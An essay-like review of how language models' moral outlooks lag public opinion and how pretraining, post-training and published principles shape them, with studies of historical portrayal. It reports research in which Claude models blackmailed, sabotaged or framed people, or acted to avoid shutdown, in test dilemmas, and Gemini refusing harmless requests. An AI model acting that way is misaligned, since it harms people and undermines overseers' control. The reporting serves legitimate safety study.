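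Correcting for a lag is risky because opinion can reverse, as the recent decline shows. Suppose a model's outlook dates from 2022, and a developer assumes that the trend of 2009 to 2019 continued. The corrected estimate for 2026 would be 80%, 15 points too high, while the uncorrected estimate of 71% would be only 6 points too high. A reversal can also make a very old outlook look accurate. Support was 64% in 2017, so a model whose outlook dates from that year would be within a point of the 2026 figure. Daryani and colleagues' models reproduced few of the reversals in their survey data, so there is little reason to expect a model to predict one.

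The parties have also moved differently, which the national figure doesn't show. In Gallup's *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (2026), support among Republicans drops from 55% in 2022 to 37% in 2026, while support among Democrats stays at 87%. At that rate, a two-year-old estimate would be 9 points too high for Republicans and correct for Democrats. Republicans' views on the morality of same-sex relations are now similar to those they held between 2005 and 2014, so a model trained on text about Republicans from that period might describe them better than one trained on text from 2022.

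Other moral attitudes have also changed direction. The share of Americans who find it morally acceptable to have a baby outside marriage fell from 70% in 2022 to 58% in 2026, according to Good Faith Media's *Gallup Poll Finds Increasingly Restrictive Beliefs on Morality of Several Issues* (2026). The share fell by an average of 3 points a year, faster than support for same-sex marriage rose in the 2010s.

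### Whether models follow opinion that moves

In *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?*, Parikh, Cen and Podimata (2026) examined how well models followed candidates' popularity during the 2024 US presidential election. They used records from a project that had questioned models almost daily. Each model predicted what percentage of voters would tell exit pollsters they had a favourable opinion of Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. They compared the predictions with five polls from July to October.

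All nine versions that gave usable answers about Harris overestimated how many people viewed her favourably. The median prediction was around 60%, which was 10 to 15 points above the polls' average. GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo predicted more than 80%. The errors for Trump were generally smaller, and their direction depended on the poll. Many models repeated the same figure for Harris for several days in a row, and GPT-4o never changed its figure for Trump.

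These errors may not be due to a lag. Parikh and colleagues suggest that the models were trained on much less text about Harris as a candidate than about Trump, but they did not check whether the predictions matched older polls of Harris. The models were also predicting what voters would say after the election, while the polls recorded what adults, registered voters or likely voters thought at the time. Several models refused to answer, and those that did answer may have been unusually prone to giving confident figures.

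The study tests recent knowledge more than morals. A candidate's popularity can change within weeks, whereas a change in a moral norm usually takes years and produces much more text, so a model that misses changes in popularity may still pick up moral change. The models were also estimating opinion, not giving their own verdicts.

Another study covered a longer period but a narrower subject. In *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts*, Giarimpampa, Meier and colleagues (2026) had seven models estimate the results of an industry survey of security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's computers for attacks. The survey covered every year from 2017 to 2025 except 2020. For each year, they ran every model ten times and asked for answers that reflected practice at the time.

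The estimates matched the real results poorly in every year and barely followed the changes between years. They were no better for surveys from before the models' cutoffs than for later ones, even for GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose training text ends in 2021. This doesn't show that cutoffs are harmless, because if a model estimates the 2018 survey badly even with text from 2018 available to it, its estimates for 2024 may have no room to get worse.

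Few people write publicly about staffing and software in security centres, so models may know much more about moral attitudes. Still, the weak response to a named year resembles what Saha and colleagues found for social attitudes.

A more direct test would use a norm or term that changed on a known date. In November 2022, for instance, the World Health Organization recommended replacing the name "monkeypox" with "mpox" because the old name had attracted racist and stigmatising language. A researcher could take base models with successive cutoffs and have each continue sentences that describe the disease without naming it. The time from November 2022 to the first cutoff at which "mpox" becomes more likely than "monkeypox" would measure the writing delay. Disease names that did not change would control for other differences between the models.

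This would only measure vocabulary. To test the attitude behind the change, the researcher could ask each model to choose a name for an invented disease and see whether it avoids naming it after a place or group of people.

### Ways to bring a model up to date

The most thorough remedy is to train a new model on newer text. This resets the time since release to zero, and the release gap can be as short as three months, as it was for Claude Opus 5.5. Retraining does less to reduce the writing delay, because most of the new corpus will be the same text as before. If a corpus covers ten years evenly, one more year of text is only an eleventh of the enlarged corpus. A new release also doesn't help people who keep using the old model. OpenAI normally gives at least six months' notice before retiring a generally available model, and Anthropic gives at least 60 days.

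Anthropic acknowledges that retiring old models takes them away from researchers who need them for comparison. It has committed to preserving its models' weights and hopes to make past models publicly available again.

Continued pretraining, which resumes next-word prediction on recent text from an existing base model, is cheaper than training a new model. The main danger is forgetting, which Li and colleagues reduced by mixing in older text. But the older text also reinforces the older norm. Suppose 90% of new passages on a subject support a new norm and 20% of old passages do. If the developer uses equal numbers of each, the best estimate of the probability that the next passage supports the new norm is only 55%. Using new text alone would raise this to 90%, but the model might lose information about earlier periods.

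The developer must also train the updated base model to be an assistant again, and could bring back older judgments by reusing old ratings and example answers. Outsiders can try all of this only with models they can download. OpenAI is closing even its self-serve fine-tuning service, and existing customers cannot start new training jobs from 6 January 2027.

Web search can supply a page written on the day of the question, which avoids both the release gap and the time in service. In Parikh and colleagues' study, however, models with web search changed their predictions more often than models without it but overestimated Harris's popularity in much the same way. Those models were from 2024, and newer ones may use search results better. But search only helps when a model uses it, and a model has no particular cue that a norm it learned is outdated, so it may search when asked for the latest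 poll but not when asked for help with a wedding speech.

Developers can also describe recent changes in the system prompt, the instructions that a model receives with every conversation. Willison (2026) quotes a notice in Claude Opus 5's system prompt about events after the model's training text ended: Anthropic suspended access to two models on 12 June 2026 to comply with US export controls, and restored it on 1 July. Anthropic instructs Claude to confirm these events if asked, and to check for newer information when it can search.

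A paragraph is enough to describe an event like this, but a norm applies to many situations that the writer can't list in advance. Someone at the company would also have to decide which changes in public morals to include in the notice. Giving the model only the current date avoids that decision but doesn't tell it what has changed since its cutoff.

### Why looking up a norm differs from judging by it

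Suppose a model's training text ends in 2008, and a developer adds a note that most Americans now support same-sex marriage. If someone asks what most Americans think about same-sex marriage, the model can repeat the note. Then a teacher asks it for a letter inviting pupils' families to a school play, and the letter begins "Dear mothers and fathers". The request didn't mention marriage, so the note may not have affected the letter, and the greeting reflects the typical family in the training text.

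A norm also comes with reasons, which a poll or a glossary may leave out. A model that has only looked up "mpox" can substitute it for "monkeypox", but a model that has also learned why people objected to the old name can recognise the same problem in a disease name that isn't in any glossary.

A model also should not simply adopt whatever norm it finds. If it based its moral judgments on the latest Gallup poll, it would have become less accepting of gay and lesbian relations between 2022 and 2023 without any new argument against them. Anyone able to influence such a model's search results could also influence its moral judgments.

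A researcher could test how well a remedy works by giving a model a note stating the new norm, then setting it three kinds of task: stating the norm, applying it to a case that mentions the subject, and doing ordinary work where the norm matters but isn't mentioned, such as the letter to families. The researcher would give the same tasks to a copy of the model that had continued pretraining on recent text instead of receiving the note. If both copies state the norm correctly but only the retrained one writes to "parents and carers", the note has given the model the information but hasn't changed how it does ordinary work.

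## Separating the effect of pretraining from that of later training

Post-training can update a model's outlook, but only to the time when a developer hired raters, wrote guidelines and chose principles. An assistant's attitudes can therefore come from two periods. Its base model may have learned mostly from web pages of the 2010s, and the example answers used in post-training may reflect what a few dozen people thought acceptable in 2022.

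### How later judgments get into a model

Later training can change a model's values most directly through example answers. Bhatia and colleagues estimated the stances expressed in their two collections of examples on the topics they tested. In WildChat, 72.3% of the relevant examples were neutral, and in Alpaca 67% were supportive. Models trained on each collection leaned the same way as its examples, although both collections are meant to teach models to follow instructions.

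A model can learn a moral judgment from a rater's choice between two answers only if the answers differ morally. If both approve of working wives, for example, choosing the more polite one teaches the model nothing about that issue. Bhatia and colleagues found that most pairs of answers in UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, two popular collections of ratings, differed in length, tone or style.

Developers also use AI judges, which carry forward the standards of the time when they were trained. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe trying to select examples of an AI refusing to sabotage a rival or to save itself from being shut down. Selecting them with Anthropic's preference model, a program that scores answers, worked worse than having a chat model check that the AI had refused. The researchers believe that the preference model had a poor sense of good behaviour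 in such situations. A judge trained before a moral norm changed could fail in the same way. Talkie had the opposite problem, because a modern judge scored a model of 1930.

Some developers also publish the principles they want a model to follow. In the podcast episode *Scaling Laws*, Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell (2026) discuss how Anthropic uses its 20,000-word constitution for Claude in both supervised learning (training on example answers) and reinforcement learning (training on scores). *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) is dated 21 January 2026 and lists "several Claude models" among its authors, so the judgments of earlier models may have influenced it too.

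Published principles are easier to date than ratings. OpenAI publishes its principles in the Model Spec, whose web address includes the version's date, such as 18 August 2026. Anthropic deliberately changed a norm in its constitution. According to Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026), the earlier constitution focused on explicit principles and guardrails, while the new one relies more on judging each situation. This changed how Claude should reach a moral decision, but it doesn't show that Anthropic changed its position on any particular subject, such as marriage. To find such a change, a researcher could compare two dated versions line by line, then test models trained before and after the revision.

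The principles can influence a model before they are published. Kutasov and colleagues applied their methods, which include training on documents about the constitution, to every Claude model from Opus 4.5 on. Anthropic released Opus 4.5 two months before it published the constitution, so it was probably already using some version of the text.

### Who the raters were

Developers rarely say who rated their models' answers, but OpenAI did for InstructGPT, an early model that learned to follow instructions from human feedback. According to Santurkar and colleagues' summary of OpenAI's account, the raters were mostly young, college-educated, and Southeast Asian or White. Almost none were 65 or older.

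Young raters do not necessarily push a model towards newer attitudes. They might make its answers more liberal than the national average on questions where younger people are more liberal. But their ratings would make its answers about working wives slightly less favourable than the average, because YouGov found less approval among adults under 30 than among the oldest group.

Another documented case is ETHICS, a collection of more than 130,000 short moral scenarios that researchers use to test models and sometimes to train them. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) reports that the creators of ETHICS hired English-speaking crowdworkers in the United States, Canada and Britain, and kept a scenario only if enough workers agreed, for example four out of five. This makes the labels more reliable, but people often disagree about a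 norm while it is changing, so a collection built this way may contain very little about the moral changes of its own time.

### The same questions at every stage

A researcher can separate the effects of the training stages by putting the same questions to the base model, to checkpoints (copies saved during post-training) and to the finished assistant. Each stage's effect is the difference between the answers before and after it. If approval of working wives is 55% in the base model, 88% after training on example answers and 90% in the finished assistant, training on the examples produced most of the change.

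Bhatia and colleagues asked each checkpoint 550 questions on 11 topics, five times each, and used GPT-4o to classify the answers as supportive, neutral or opposed. Two of the researchers checked 100 of the classifications and agreed with 92%.

The conclusion that ordinary preference training changes little holds better for some topics than for others. The table shows the increase in the share of supportive answers from training on the UltraFeedback ratings. PPO trains a model on scores from a separate reward model, DPO is the direct preference optimisation used for Talkie, and SimPO is a simpler variant of DPO.

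| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +5 points | +7 points | +11 points |
| Immigration | +11 points | +2 points | +18 points |
| Climate change | +20 points | +1 point | +27 points |

Bhatia and colleagues call these changes minimal, but the 18-point rise on immigration is larger than the 15-point rise that training on Alpaca's example answers produced in a small Llama model. Preference training can evidently change a model's values on some topics, even when nobody designed the ratings to do so.

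The training method also made a large difference with 9,453 pairs of answers that the researchers built to have opposed stances. When the supportive answer was preferred, DPO raised a small Llama model's support for immigration by 53 points and SimPO raised it by 15, while PPO left it unchanged. PPO penalizes moving away from the starting model, and here the penalty was strong enough to preserve the earlier stance. When the opposing answer was preferred, DPO moved the model only part of the way toward opposition. New ratings may therefore fail to overturn a position that a model learned from older example answers.

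An earlier study by Santurkar and colleagues compared nine models, all now obsolete, with 60 groups of Americans on 1,498 survey questions. In the alignment scores below, 1 is a perfect match.

| Group | OpenAI base (davinci) | OpenAI tuned (text-davinci-003) | AI21 base (j1-grande) | AI21 tuned (j1-grande-v2-beta) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 | 0.805 | 0.778 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 | 0.810 | 0.804 |
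| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 | 0.786 | 0.788 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 | 0.825 | 0.813 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 | 0.794 | 0.790 |

The OpenAI base model's answers were closest to those of moderates and people on low incomes, and the tuned model's to those of liberals and people on high incomes. But the tuned model matched every group in the table worse than the base model did, including liberals. It usually put more than 99% of its probability on one answer, while the answers of any real group are more varied. The tuned model from AI21, another developer, stayed close to its base model, so human feedback doesn't always produce such a shift.

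Santurkar and colleagues warn against attributing the OpenAI result to the raters, because the raters and data behind OpenAI's commercial models are not public. They also had to rely on incomplete public descriptions to decide which models were base models. The raters could still explain the result, since liberal, educated people resemble the group that OpenAI described. Liu and colleagues made a similar conjecture to explain why newer surveys fitted their models best.

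### Why a base model can seem to know less than it does

A base model may answer a moral question badly because it doesn't treat the prompt as a question. Comparing it with the finished assistant then overstates how much the model learned about morality in post-training.

Alizadeh and colleagues tested this with Internal Coherence Maximization, which labels scenarios without correct answers supplied by people. It starts with a few scenarios that have random labels, such as "true" or "false" for a claim that an action was wrong. It then adds and revises labels so that the base model can predict each one from the others, while avoiding contradictions. On everyday moral questions from ETHICS, this raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 65% to 86%, and that of a small Mistral model from 67% to 96%.

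They also tested whether four models would affirm human rights for 213 kinds of people. The base models failed on 11.97% of the statements and the chat versions on 9.85%, while the coherence method reduced failures to 4.1%. On this test, the coherence method, which uses no human labels, brought out more of what the base models had learned than ordinary post-training did.

Some of these failures may not reflect prejudice, however. Half of the statements say that a group has a right (for example, "women have the right to equal pay"), and the other half say that the group should have it. The models failed much less often on the second half. When a model rejects a statement from the first half, its answer may be a factual claim, correct or not, that some countries deny the group that right.

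High accuracy on ETHICS also means agreement with recent crowdworkers, so the labels the method found must fit a fairly modern outlook. The method might bring out an older, equally coherent outlook in a period model. Researchers could avoid the influence of Claude's judgments by trying it on Talkie's base model.

### Crossing old and new text with old and new answers

Comparing a model at different stages of training shows when an attitude changed, but it doesn't fully separate the effects of pretraining and post-training. Bhatia and colleagues leave that separation to future work. One way to do it would be to train each of two base models on each of two sets of example answers.

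Talkie and its modern twin could serve as the base models. A researcher would write one set of answers to fit opinion in the 1930s and another to fit opinion in the 2020s, leaving work and family out of both. Training a separate copy of each base model on each set would give four assistants. The researcher would then ask the assistants directly about working wives, and also ask them to plan a couple's move, with a prompt that doesn't say whose career should come first. The results in the table are invented.

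| Base model | Example answers | Approves of working wives | Follows the husband's career |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie | 1930s opinion | 20% | 90% |
| Talkie | 2020s opinion | 80% | 85% |
| Modern twin | 1930s opinion | 30% | 65% |
| Modern twin | 2020s opinion | 90% | 60% |

In this example, newer post-training answers raise stated approval by 60 points, and newer pretraining text raises it by 10. For the couple's move, newer pretraining text lowers the share that follows the husband's career by 25 points, and newer answers lower it by 5. What the assistant says about working wives would then come mainly from post-training, and what it assumes about them mainly from pretraining. Some of the pretraining text's effect could still come from differences in subject matter between the two corpora.

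### What one-sided training takes away

Post-training can also make a model less able to express views it was not trained to favour. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) studied this with everyday decisions where two cultural values lead to different but reasonable choices. They used six scales, including one from collectivism to individualism. They trained Llama 3.1, Gemma 4 and GPT-4.1 mini towards one end of a scale at a time and tested them throughout. They kept all questions about work and family out of the training.

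The tests at each checkpoint measured which option the model chose by default, whether it could choose according to either value when told to, and whether it could recognise which option matched each value.

When trained on example answers, the models chose the favoured option on nearly all held-back questions early in the first pass through the data. The preference carried over to questions about work and family, and to answers in the models' own words, although the training used only multiple-choice questions. With more training, the models became worse at following instructions to take the opposing view. In most of these failures, they could no longer recognise which option expressed that view, and only a small share were refusals. Training from ratings had similar effects.

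The loss was largely reversible. By the end of training, Llama's abilities to recognise and to follow the opposing value were both close to zero. A little further training on recognition questions raised both to over 90% on new questions, while the model mostly kept its trained default. Part of this recovery may have come from the similar wording of the two kinds of prompt.

These experiments used a deliberately one-sided signal, so they don't show how much commercial assistants have lost. They also concerned cultural values rather than values from earlier eras. If the result extends to old attitudes, an assistant's modern view of working wives would be poor evidence that post-training had erased the older one. A little training might easily restore the older view even if it were hard to bring out with a prompt.

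Dierking and colleagues also propose a way to keep several views in a model's answers. The developer sets a target share for each view, separately from the ratings. In the mathematical optimum, the resulting share of each view is proportional to:

(share after ordinary training)^(1 − α) × (target share)^α

The setting α runs from 0, which ignores the target, to 1, which matches it exactly. Suppose a model given ordinary training expresses one view in 95% of answers and the opposite view in 5%, while the target is 60% and 40%. Setting α to 0.5 would lower the first view's share to 84%. In two preliminary experiments, a practical version of the method moved a model's answers closer to the target. A developer could take the target from the latest survey and update it with each new wave, though the target would also reflect the views of a particular time.

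### How far alignment training carries over

Kutasov and colleagues tested Claude models in fictional dilemmas where an AI could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of cases. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in very similar dilemmas reduced the rate only to 15%. When the examples also explained the ethical reasons for the decision, the rate fell to about 3%. Training on nearly three times as much of this material reduced it to about 1%.

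A set of quite different conversations, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave advice, worked just as well with 3 million tokens as the larger set of dilemmas did with about 85 million. It also led to better results on a broader audit of the model's behaviour. Direct training on dilemmas carried over less well. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had received such training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations.

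Training on documents about the constitution and on stories about well-behaved AIs also helped, reducing the blackmail rate in one experiment from 65% to 19%. The improvement from the documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), from another team at Anthropic, is less encouraging. It reports that alignment training often generalises poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This fits the weak results Kutasov and colleagues got from training on near-copies of the test. Their successes came from severe and unusual dilemmas, so they don't show that the same methods would change an assumption in a routine task.

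Neither source tested old moral attitudes, so applying their findings to those attitudes is an inference. If the results of the advice training extend to them, explaining why a wife's career matters as much as her husband's could change how a model plans a couple's move. On Lindsey's account, many such attempts would probably have a smaller effect. For example, the model might give a modern answer when asked whether married women should work but still plan the move around the husband's career.

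Kutasov and colleagues also think that a model tends to fall back on what it learned in pretraining when safety training hasn't covered a situation. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. By the same reasoning, a model might show older attitudes when it plays a character or makes a decision that its training didn't cover. The covert stereotypes that Hofmann and colleagues found fit this explanation, because the models gave more favourable answers when the prompt mentioned race.

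After training on the constitution, models gave different answers to "what does Claude think" and "what do you think", and some of this difference remained in Opus 4.5. A researcher who wants to determine which era a model's moral judgments reflect should therefore ask both ways.

Reading a model's explanations may not reveal an old assumption either. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Comparing the model's choices in prompts that differ by one detail avoids this problem because it doesn't rely on the model's explanations.

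### Correction or snapshot

One view is that post-training uses current judgment to correct what a model learned from old text. In a corpus, the people who wrote the most about a subject have the most influence, and nobody chose that balance on moral grounds. Raters and the people who write a model's principles can reject the majority view of 1936 for good reasons, however many passages repeat it. Chat models failed less often on human rights, which supports this view, though the improvement was only about two percentage points.

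The opposing view is that post-training locks in the judgment of a small group at one date. A corpus at least has millions of authors, while the constitution has five named human authors and an unstated number of other contributors. Training can also make a passing judgment look settled. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 assigned a probability of more than 99% to approving of Joe Biden's performance as president, and a copy of it would still do so years after he left office.

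Both views can be true of the same model. Post-training may replace an attitude from 1936 with a better one and also lock in an opinion from 2022 that most people later abandon. The first view is more convincing when the raters or authors had a good reason for their judgment, and the second when they only followed prevailing opinion.

Defenders of written principles can reply that a document is much easier to revise than a corpus. *Claude's new constitution* describes the document as "no doubt flawed in many ways", and Anthropic has already replaced one version. Teaching a model a revised principle may not take much text. Kutasov and colleagues' experiment used 3 million tokens of advice, which would fill about 23 long books but is a tiny fraction of a web corpus. Still, a developer that revises its principles may keep using older ratings and judges. Bhatia and colleagues' 2025 study, for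 example, used the HH-RLHF ratings from 2022 because they were still popular.

An older model can also influence how a newer one applies a new principle. Kutasov and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 write the advice conversations and then rewrite each answer to fit the constitution better. The rate of misbehaviour after training was 19% without the rewriting and about 1% with it, but the rewriting also taught the trained model an earlier model's reading of the constitution. If a developer revised a principle about family life in 2026 and used a 2024 model to rewrite the examples, the next model could learn some of the old assumptions along with the new wording.

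A researcher could check for this with two judges, one trained before the norm changed and one after. Each would score the same answers under the old and new versions of the document. If switching to the new version changes the newer judge's scores but hardly changes the older judge's, the developer needs to replace the older judge as well as the document.

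## Checking how a model portrays and judges past societies

Training a model to suit present-day judgments can cause the opposite error of carrying present values into the past. For example, the model might write a story set in 1936 in which a banker's wife takes a job and none of the neighbours objects. Historians call this anachronism, which *In Defense of Presentism* (Armitage, 2022) describes as misunderstanding the past by applying standards or interpretations from outside the period. Presentism is a less polite word for it, and can also mean judging the past by present standards.

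A model can refer to present standards without misrepresenting the past, so it helps to separate four kinds of answer.

| Kind of answer | Example about working wives in 1936 | Failure of portrayal? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong fact | "Most Americans approved of them." | Yes |
| Anachronistic attitude | A whole town in a story treats a wife's job as nothing unusual | Yes |
| Caricature | Every man in the story despises women who work | Yes |
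| Open moral judgment | "Most Americans disapproved, and they were wrong." | No |

The caricature is false because 18% of Americans approved, and some of the others may have been thinking of the shortage of jobs. The open judgment describes the public of 1936 correctly, whether or not its moral claim is right. When a model portrays the past wrongly, the error can also spread to users. In the experiment by Yakura and colleagues, a short conversation with Talkie lowered people's opinion of earlier generations.

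### Gemini's pictures of the past

In February 2024, Google added an image generator to its Gemini chatbot, and users began posting its pictures of historical people on X. Robertson's *Google apologizes for ‘missing the mark’ after Gemini generated racially diverse Nazis*, published in The Verge, reported that a colleague had asked for a German soldier from 1943. Gemini drew what appeared to be a white man, a Black man and an Asian woman. When Robertson asked for a US senator from the 1800s, it drew what appeared to be three women of colour and an Asian American man. No woman served in the Senate until 1922. Two Black men served there in the 1870s, so an accurate set of pictures could include Black men.

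The posts don't show how often this happened. One widely shared picture showed a Black woman as a founding father of the United States, but the Associated Press (2024) could not verify what prompt produced it. When Robertson asked for the Founding Fathers, nearly all the figures were white men. Some of the criticism concerned prompts such as "an American woman", for which varied pictures are not an error.

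Google apologised on 21 February and suspended all images of people the next day. Raghavan (2024) gave two causes on 23 February in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people because its users live all over the world, but had not allowed for requests where a range made no sense. The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless requests. For instance, Robertson could not get a picture of an American president from the 1800s.

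On this account, Google tuned the system to serve a present-day aim, countering prejudice, and the system applied that tuning to pictures of every century. The resulting error was factual, but it also had moral consequences because it made past prejudice harder to see. As Robertson points out, a diverse Senate of the 1800s erases the discrimination that kept women and most people of colour out of the real one.

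Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told staff that the company would update its product guidelines, improve its launch processes and test more thoroughly, according to Michigan Public (2024). Google began restoring images of people in August 2024 with a new model, Imagen 3, at first only for paying users writing in English. Google's *New in Gemini* mentions better evaluation sets and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke failures, and rules out photorealistic pictures of identifiable people and any pictures of minors. It gives no results for historical prompts, so it doesn't show how far Google had solved the original problem. Brookings reports that critics found similar pictures of the Founding Fathers in Meta's image tool.

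Image models from other developers get the past wrong in other ways. For *Synthetic History*, De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić (2025) had three open models generate 30,000 pictures from prompts such as "A person listening to music in the 18th century". A language model listed possible anachronisms for each prompt, and three models voted on whether each one appeared in the picture. They flagged 20% of Stable Diffusion 3's pictures of the nineteenth century and 25% of its pictures of the 1930s. Anachronisms in the pictures included headphones in the eighteenth century and a laptop in the 1930s. The votes matched the majority of human judges 75% of the time, so these rates are approximate.

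The models also tended to imitate the surviving pictures of a period. Stable Diffusion XL made 93% of its seventeenth-century scenes look like engravings, and all three models drew the 1910s mostly in black and white.

The image models generally showed more white people than GPT-4o estimated for the period, the reverse of the complaint about Gemini. One model, FLUX.1, also showed more men than estimated, even in cooking scenes. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić could compare such estimates with historical data for only three subject areas, so these results partly measure one model's picture of the past against another's.

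### Writing as someone from 1914

Attitudes are easier to study in prose than in pictures. In their 2025 study of anachronism, Underwood and colleagues gave GPT-4o passages from books first published between 1905 and 1914, told it the year, and asked it to continue in the same style. They compared GPT-4o with GPT-1914, a small model trained on books from 1880 to 1914, and with a version of GPT-4o-mini fine-tuned on about 2,000 passages from the period.

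The first judge was a program trained to estimate when a text was written. The researchers compared the program's estimates for each model's prose with its estimates for real passages, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P, M) + ½ KL(Q, M)

P and Q are the two distributions of estimated dates, and M is their average. KL(P, M) adds up P × ln(P ÷ M) over all the dates. The divergence is 0 when the two distributions are identical.

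For the human tests, the researchers chose 250 passages on subjects that people now understand differently. One described Alsace as part of Germany, and another explained beriberi, a disease caused by a vitamin deficiency, as a fungal infection. Others differed from modern writing in attitude, such as descriptions of non-European places that generalised about race. The models answered short questions based on these passages. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on about 200 passages at a time and tested it on the rest.

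| Source of the text | Divergence from real passages | Experts found it plausible for 1914 | Experts picked it as the real passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, prompted | – | 48% | 4% |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 0.310 with one example, 0.350 with 20 | 64% | 10% |
| GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned | 0.002 | 80% | 30% |
| GPT-1914 | 0.006 | – | – |
| Real passages | 0 | – | 56% |

Prompting worked badly, and giving GPT-4o 20 examples instead of one did not help. Fine-tuning made the apparent dates of the model's passages almost identical to those of real ones, but a program that only estimates dates can miss an attitude that doesn't fit the period.

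The experts who rated plausibility found the task hard and often had to look things up. They agreed with each other on 79% of the answers, though some agreement was to be expected because they rated most answers plausible. Attitudes were especially hard to judge, and Underwood and colleagues ask, "How ethnocentric is ethnocentric enough to be plausible for 1914?" A rater who expects everyone in 1914 to be a bigot might accept a caricature and reject a real passage from that year.

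The last column comes from a fairer test, in which a new group of experts saw a real passage beside three model answers and had to pick the real one. They picked the real passage 83 times and the fine-tuned model's answer 45 times. When they picked one of those two, they were right 65% of the time, against 50% for guessing, so fine-tuning had made the real passage hard but not impossible to identify.

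Depending on the model, up to a fifth of answers included a disclaimer such as "in 1914, it is not yet known that", which only someone writing later would add.

### How Chronologic scores an answer

Models have improved a good deal since GPT-4o. *Chronologic*, a September 2026 benchmark by Underwood and colleagues, measures that progress with 866 questions based on 187 English-language texts from 1831 to 1930. The researchers avoided famous authors, whose words models might have memorised, and looked for texts with less common perspectives, such as the autobiography of a formerly enslaved man and books published in Bombay and Tokyo.

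Each question specifies the kind of text the answer should come from. One asks how important the British politician Thomas Macaulay was to Western education in India, according to Baman Das Basu, an Indian nationalist writing in 1922. Basu wrote that Indians had founded the Hindu College long before Macaulay's famous memorandum on education. One of the wrong options comes from an 1882 report in which the colonial government credited Macaulay with a decisive role. Because both statements are authentic but only the first fits Basu, a model that gives a single "period" view of British India will fail such questions.

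Other questions ask models to fill gaps in a passage, write dialogue for a character, supply facts or solve problems from old textbooks. Another 62 test whether a model can decline to answer. For example, the author of a 1924 radio handbook could not have explained the advantages of the ferrite rod antenna, which did not exist until the 1940s.

One scoring method is the probability test in which Talkie beat its modern twin and every other model tested. It works only on open models. The other method lets models write freely, so it also works on closed models. On 520 simpler questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 compares the model's answer with an authentic one without knowing which is which. The model passes if Claude judges its answer to be at least as good.

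The other 346 questions need a finer scale. Claude Sonnet 5 compares the model's answer with several authentic and wrong answers, following a list of reasons to reject an answer. The researchers turn the results into a strength, θ, for each answer, using the Bradley–Terry model:

probability that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(θ of B − θ of A))

One question is how a US Army engineer in 1861 would compare new rifled guns with large smooth-bore ones. An authentic answer had a strength of 1.40 and one written by a Gemini model had −1.61, so the first should win about 95% of the time. The researchers then convert the strengths to a scale on which authentic answers average 0.90.

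GPT-4o scored 0.16 on this question. It answered that the two kinds of gun would coexist "until rifled technology matures further". The judge gave no reasons, but Underwood and colleagues think this phrase probably lowered the score, because an engineer in 1861 did not know that rifled guns would win.

These are the scores for free writing, out of 100. The last column shows how much later than the requested date the answers seemed to be, on average.

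| Model | Filling gaps | Writing as a given person or text | Knowledge and reasoning | Years too modern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie, chat version | 6.3 | 32.9 | 22.6 | 12.6 |
| GPT-4o | 35.0 | 26.0 | 65.0 | 79.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.6 | 44.0 | 68.9 | 27.5 |
| GPT-4.1, fine-tuned on period text | 38.9 | 53.8 | 62.7 | 2.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 89.9 | 68.0 | 93.1 | −1.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.0 | 71.4 | 96.1 | 4.0 |

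Talkie beat GPT-4o at writing in a period voice but had trouble following instructions, and newer commercial models did far better than either. Period models may therefore be more useful for measuring how likely a statement was in the writing of their time, and present-day models for answering a student's question. Fine-tuning improved GPT-4.1's writing but sharply reduced its ability to fill gaps.

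The researchers also gave GPT-5.4 the right questions with the wrong descriptions of the writer. Its writing score fell from 68 to 54, so the model uses the description. But 54 is well above Talkie's score, which suggests much of the score depends on other things, such as following instructions.

The scores also depend on Claude's judgment. When six people compared 90 pairs of answers, they agreed with each other 67% of the time and with the automated ranking 69% of the time. The automated judge is therefore about as reliable as a person, but people often disagree about what fits a period.

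The best models are better at recognising caricatures, such as the overly pious Victorian women they write, than at avoiding them. When reasoning models were shown one of their own weak answers beside an authentic one, they picked the authentic one 71% to 84% of the time. Asking a model to check its draft against a real text from the period might therefore reduce caricature.

### Several centuries in one "old" style

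A model may identify a text as old without distinguishing one old period from another. In *Building Historical Corpora with Multimodal LLMs*, Levchenko had 11 models transcribe 1,030 pages of Russian books printed between 1750 and 1800. The models often replaced the old letters with modern equivalents, following spelling rules from 1918. Some also inserted medieval letters that Peter the Great's reform of 1708 to 1710 had removed from secular print. Levchenko concludes that the models treat historical Russian as a single "old" style.

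That conclusion is too broad for some of the models. Gemini 2.5 Flash added about one archaic letter or mark per document, while Claude 3.7 added none. Describing the period in the prompt reduced the insertions by 45%, but they were so rare that the drop could be chance. The study also covers spelling in transcriptions, not style or attitudes in new writing. Giving a Moscow merchant of 1780 the religious outlook of a medieval monk would be a similar mistake about morals, but detecting it would take a separate test.

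### The historians' dispute over presentism

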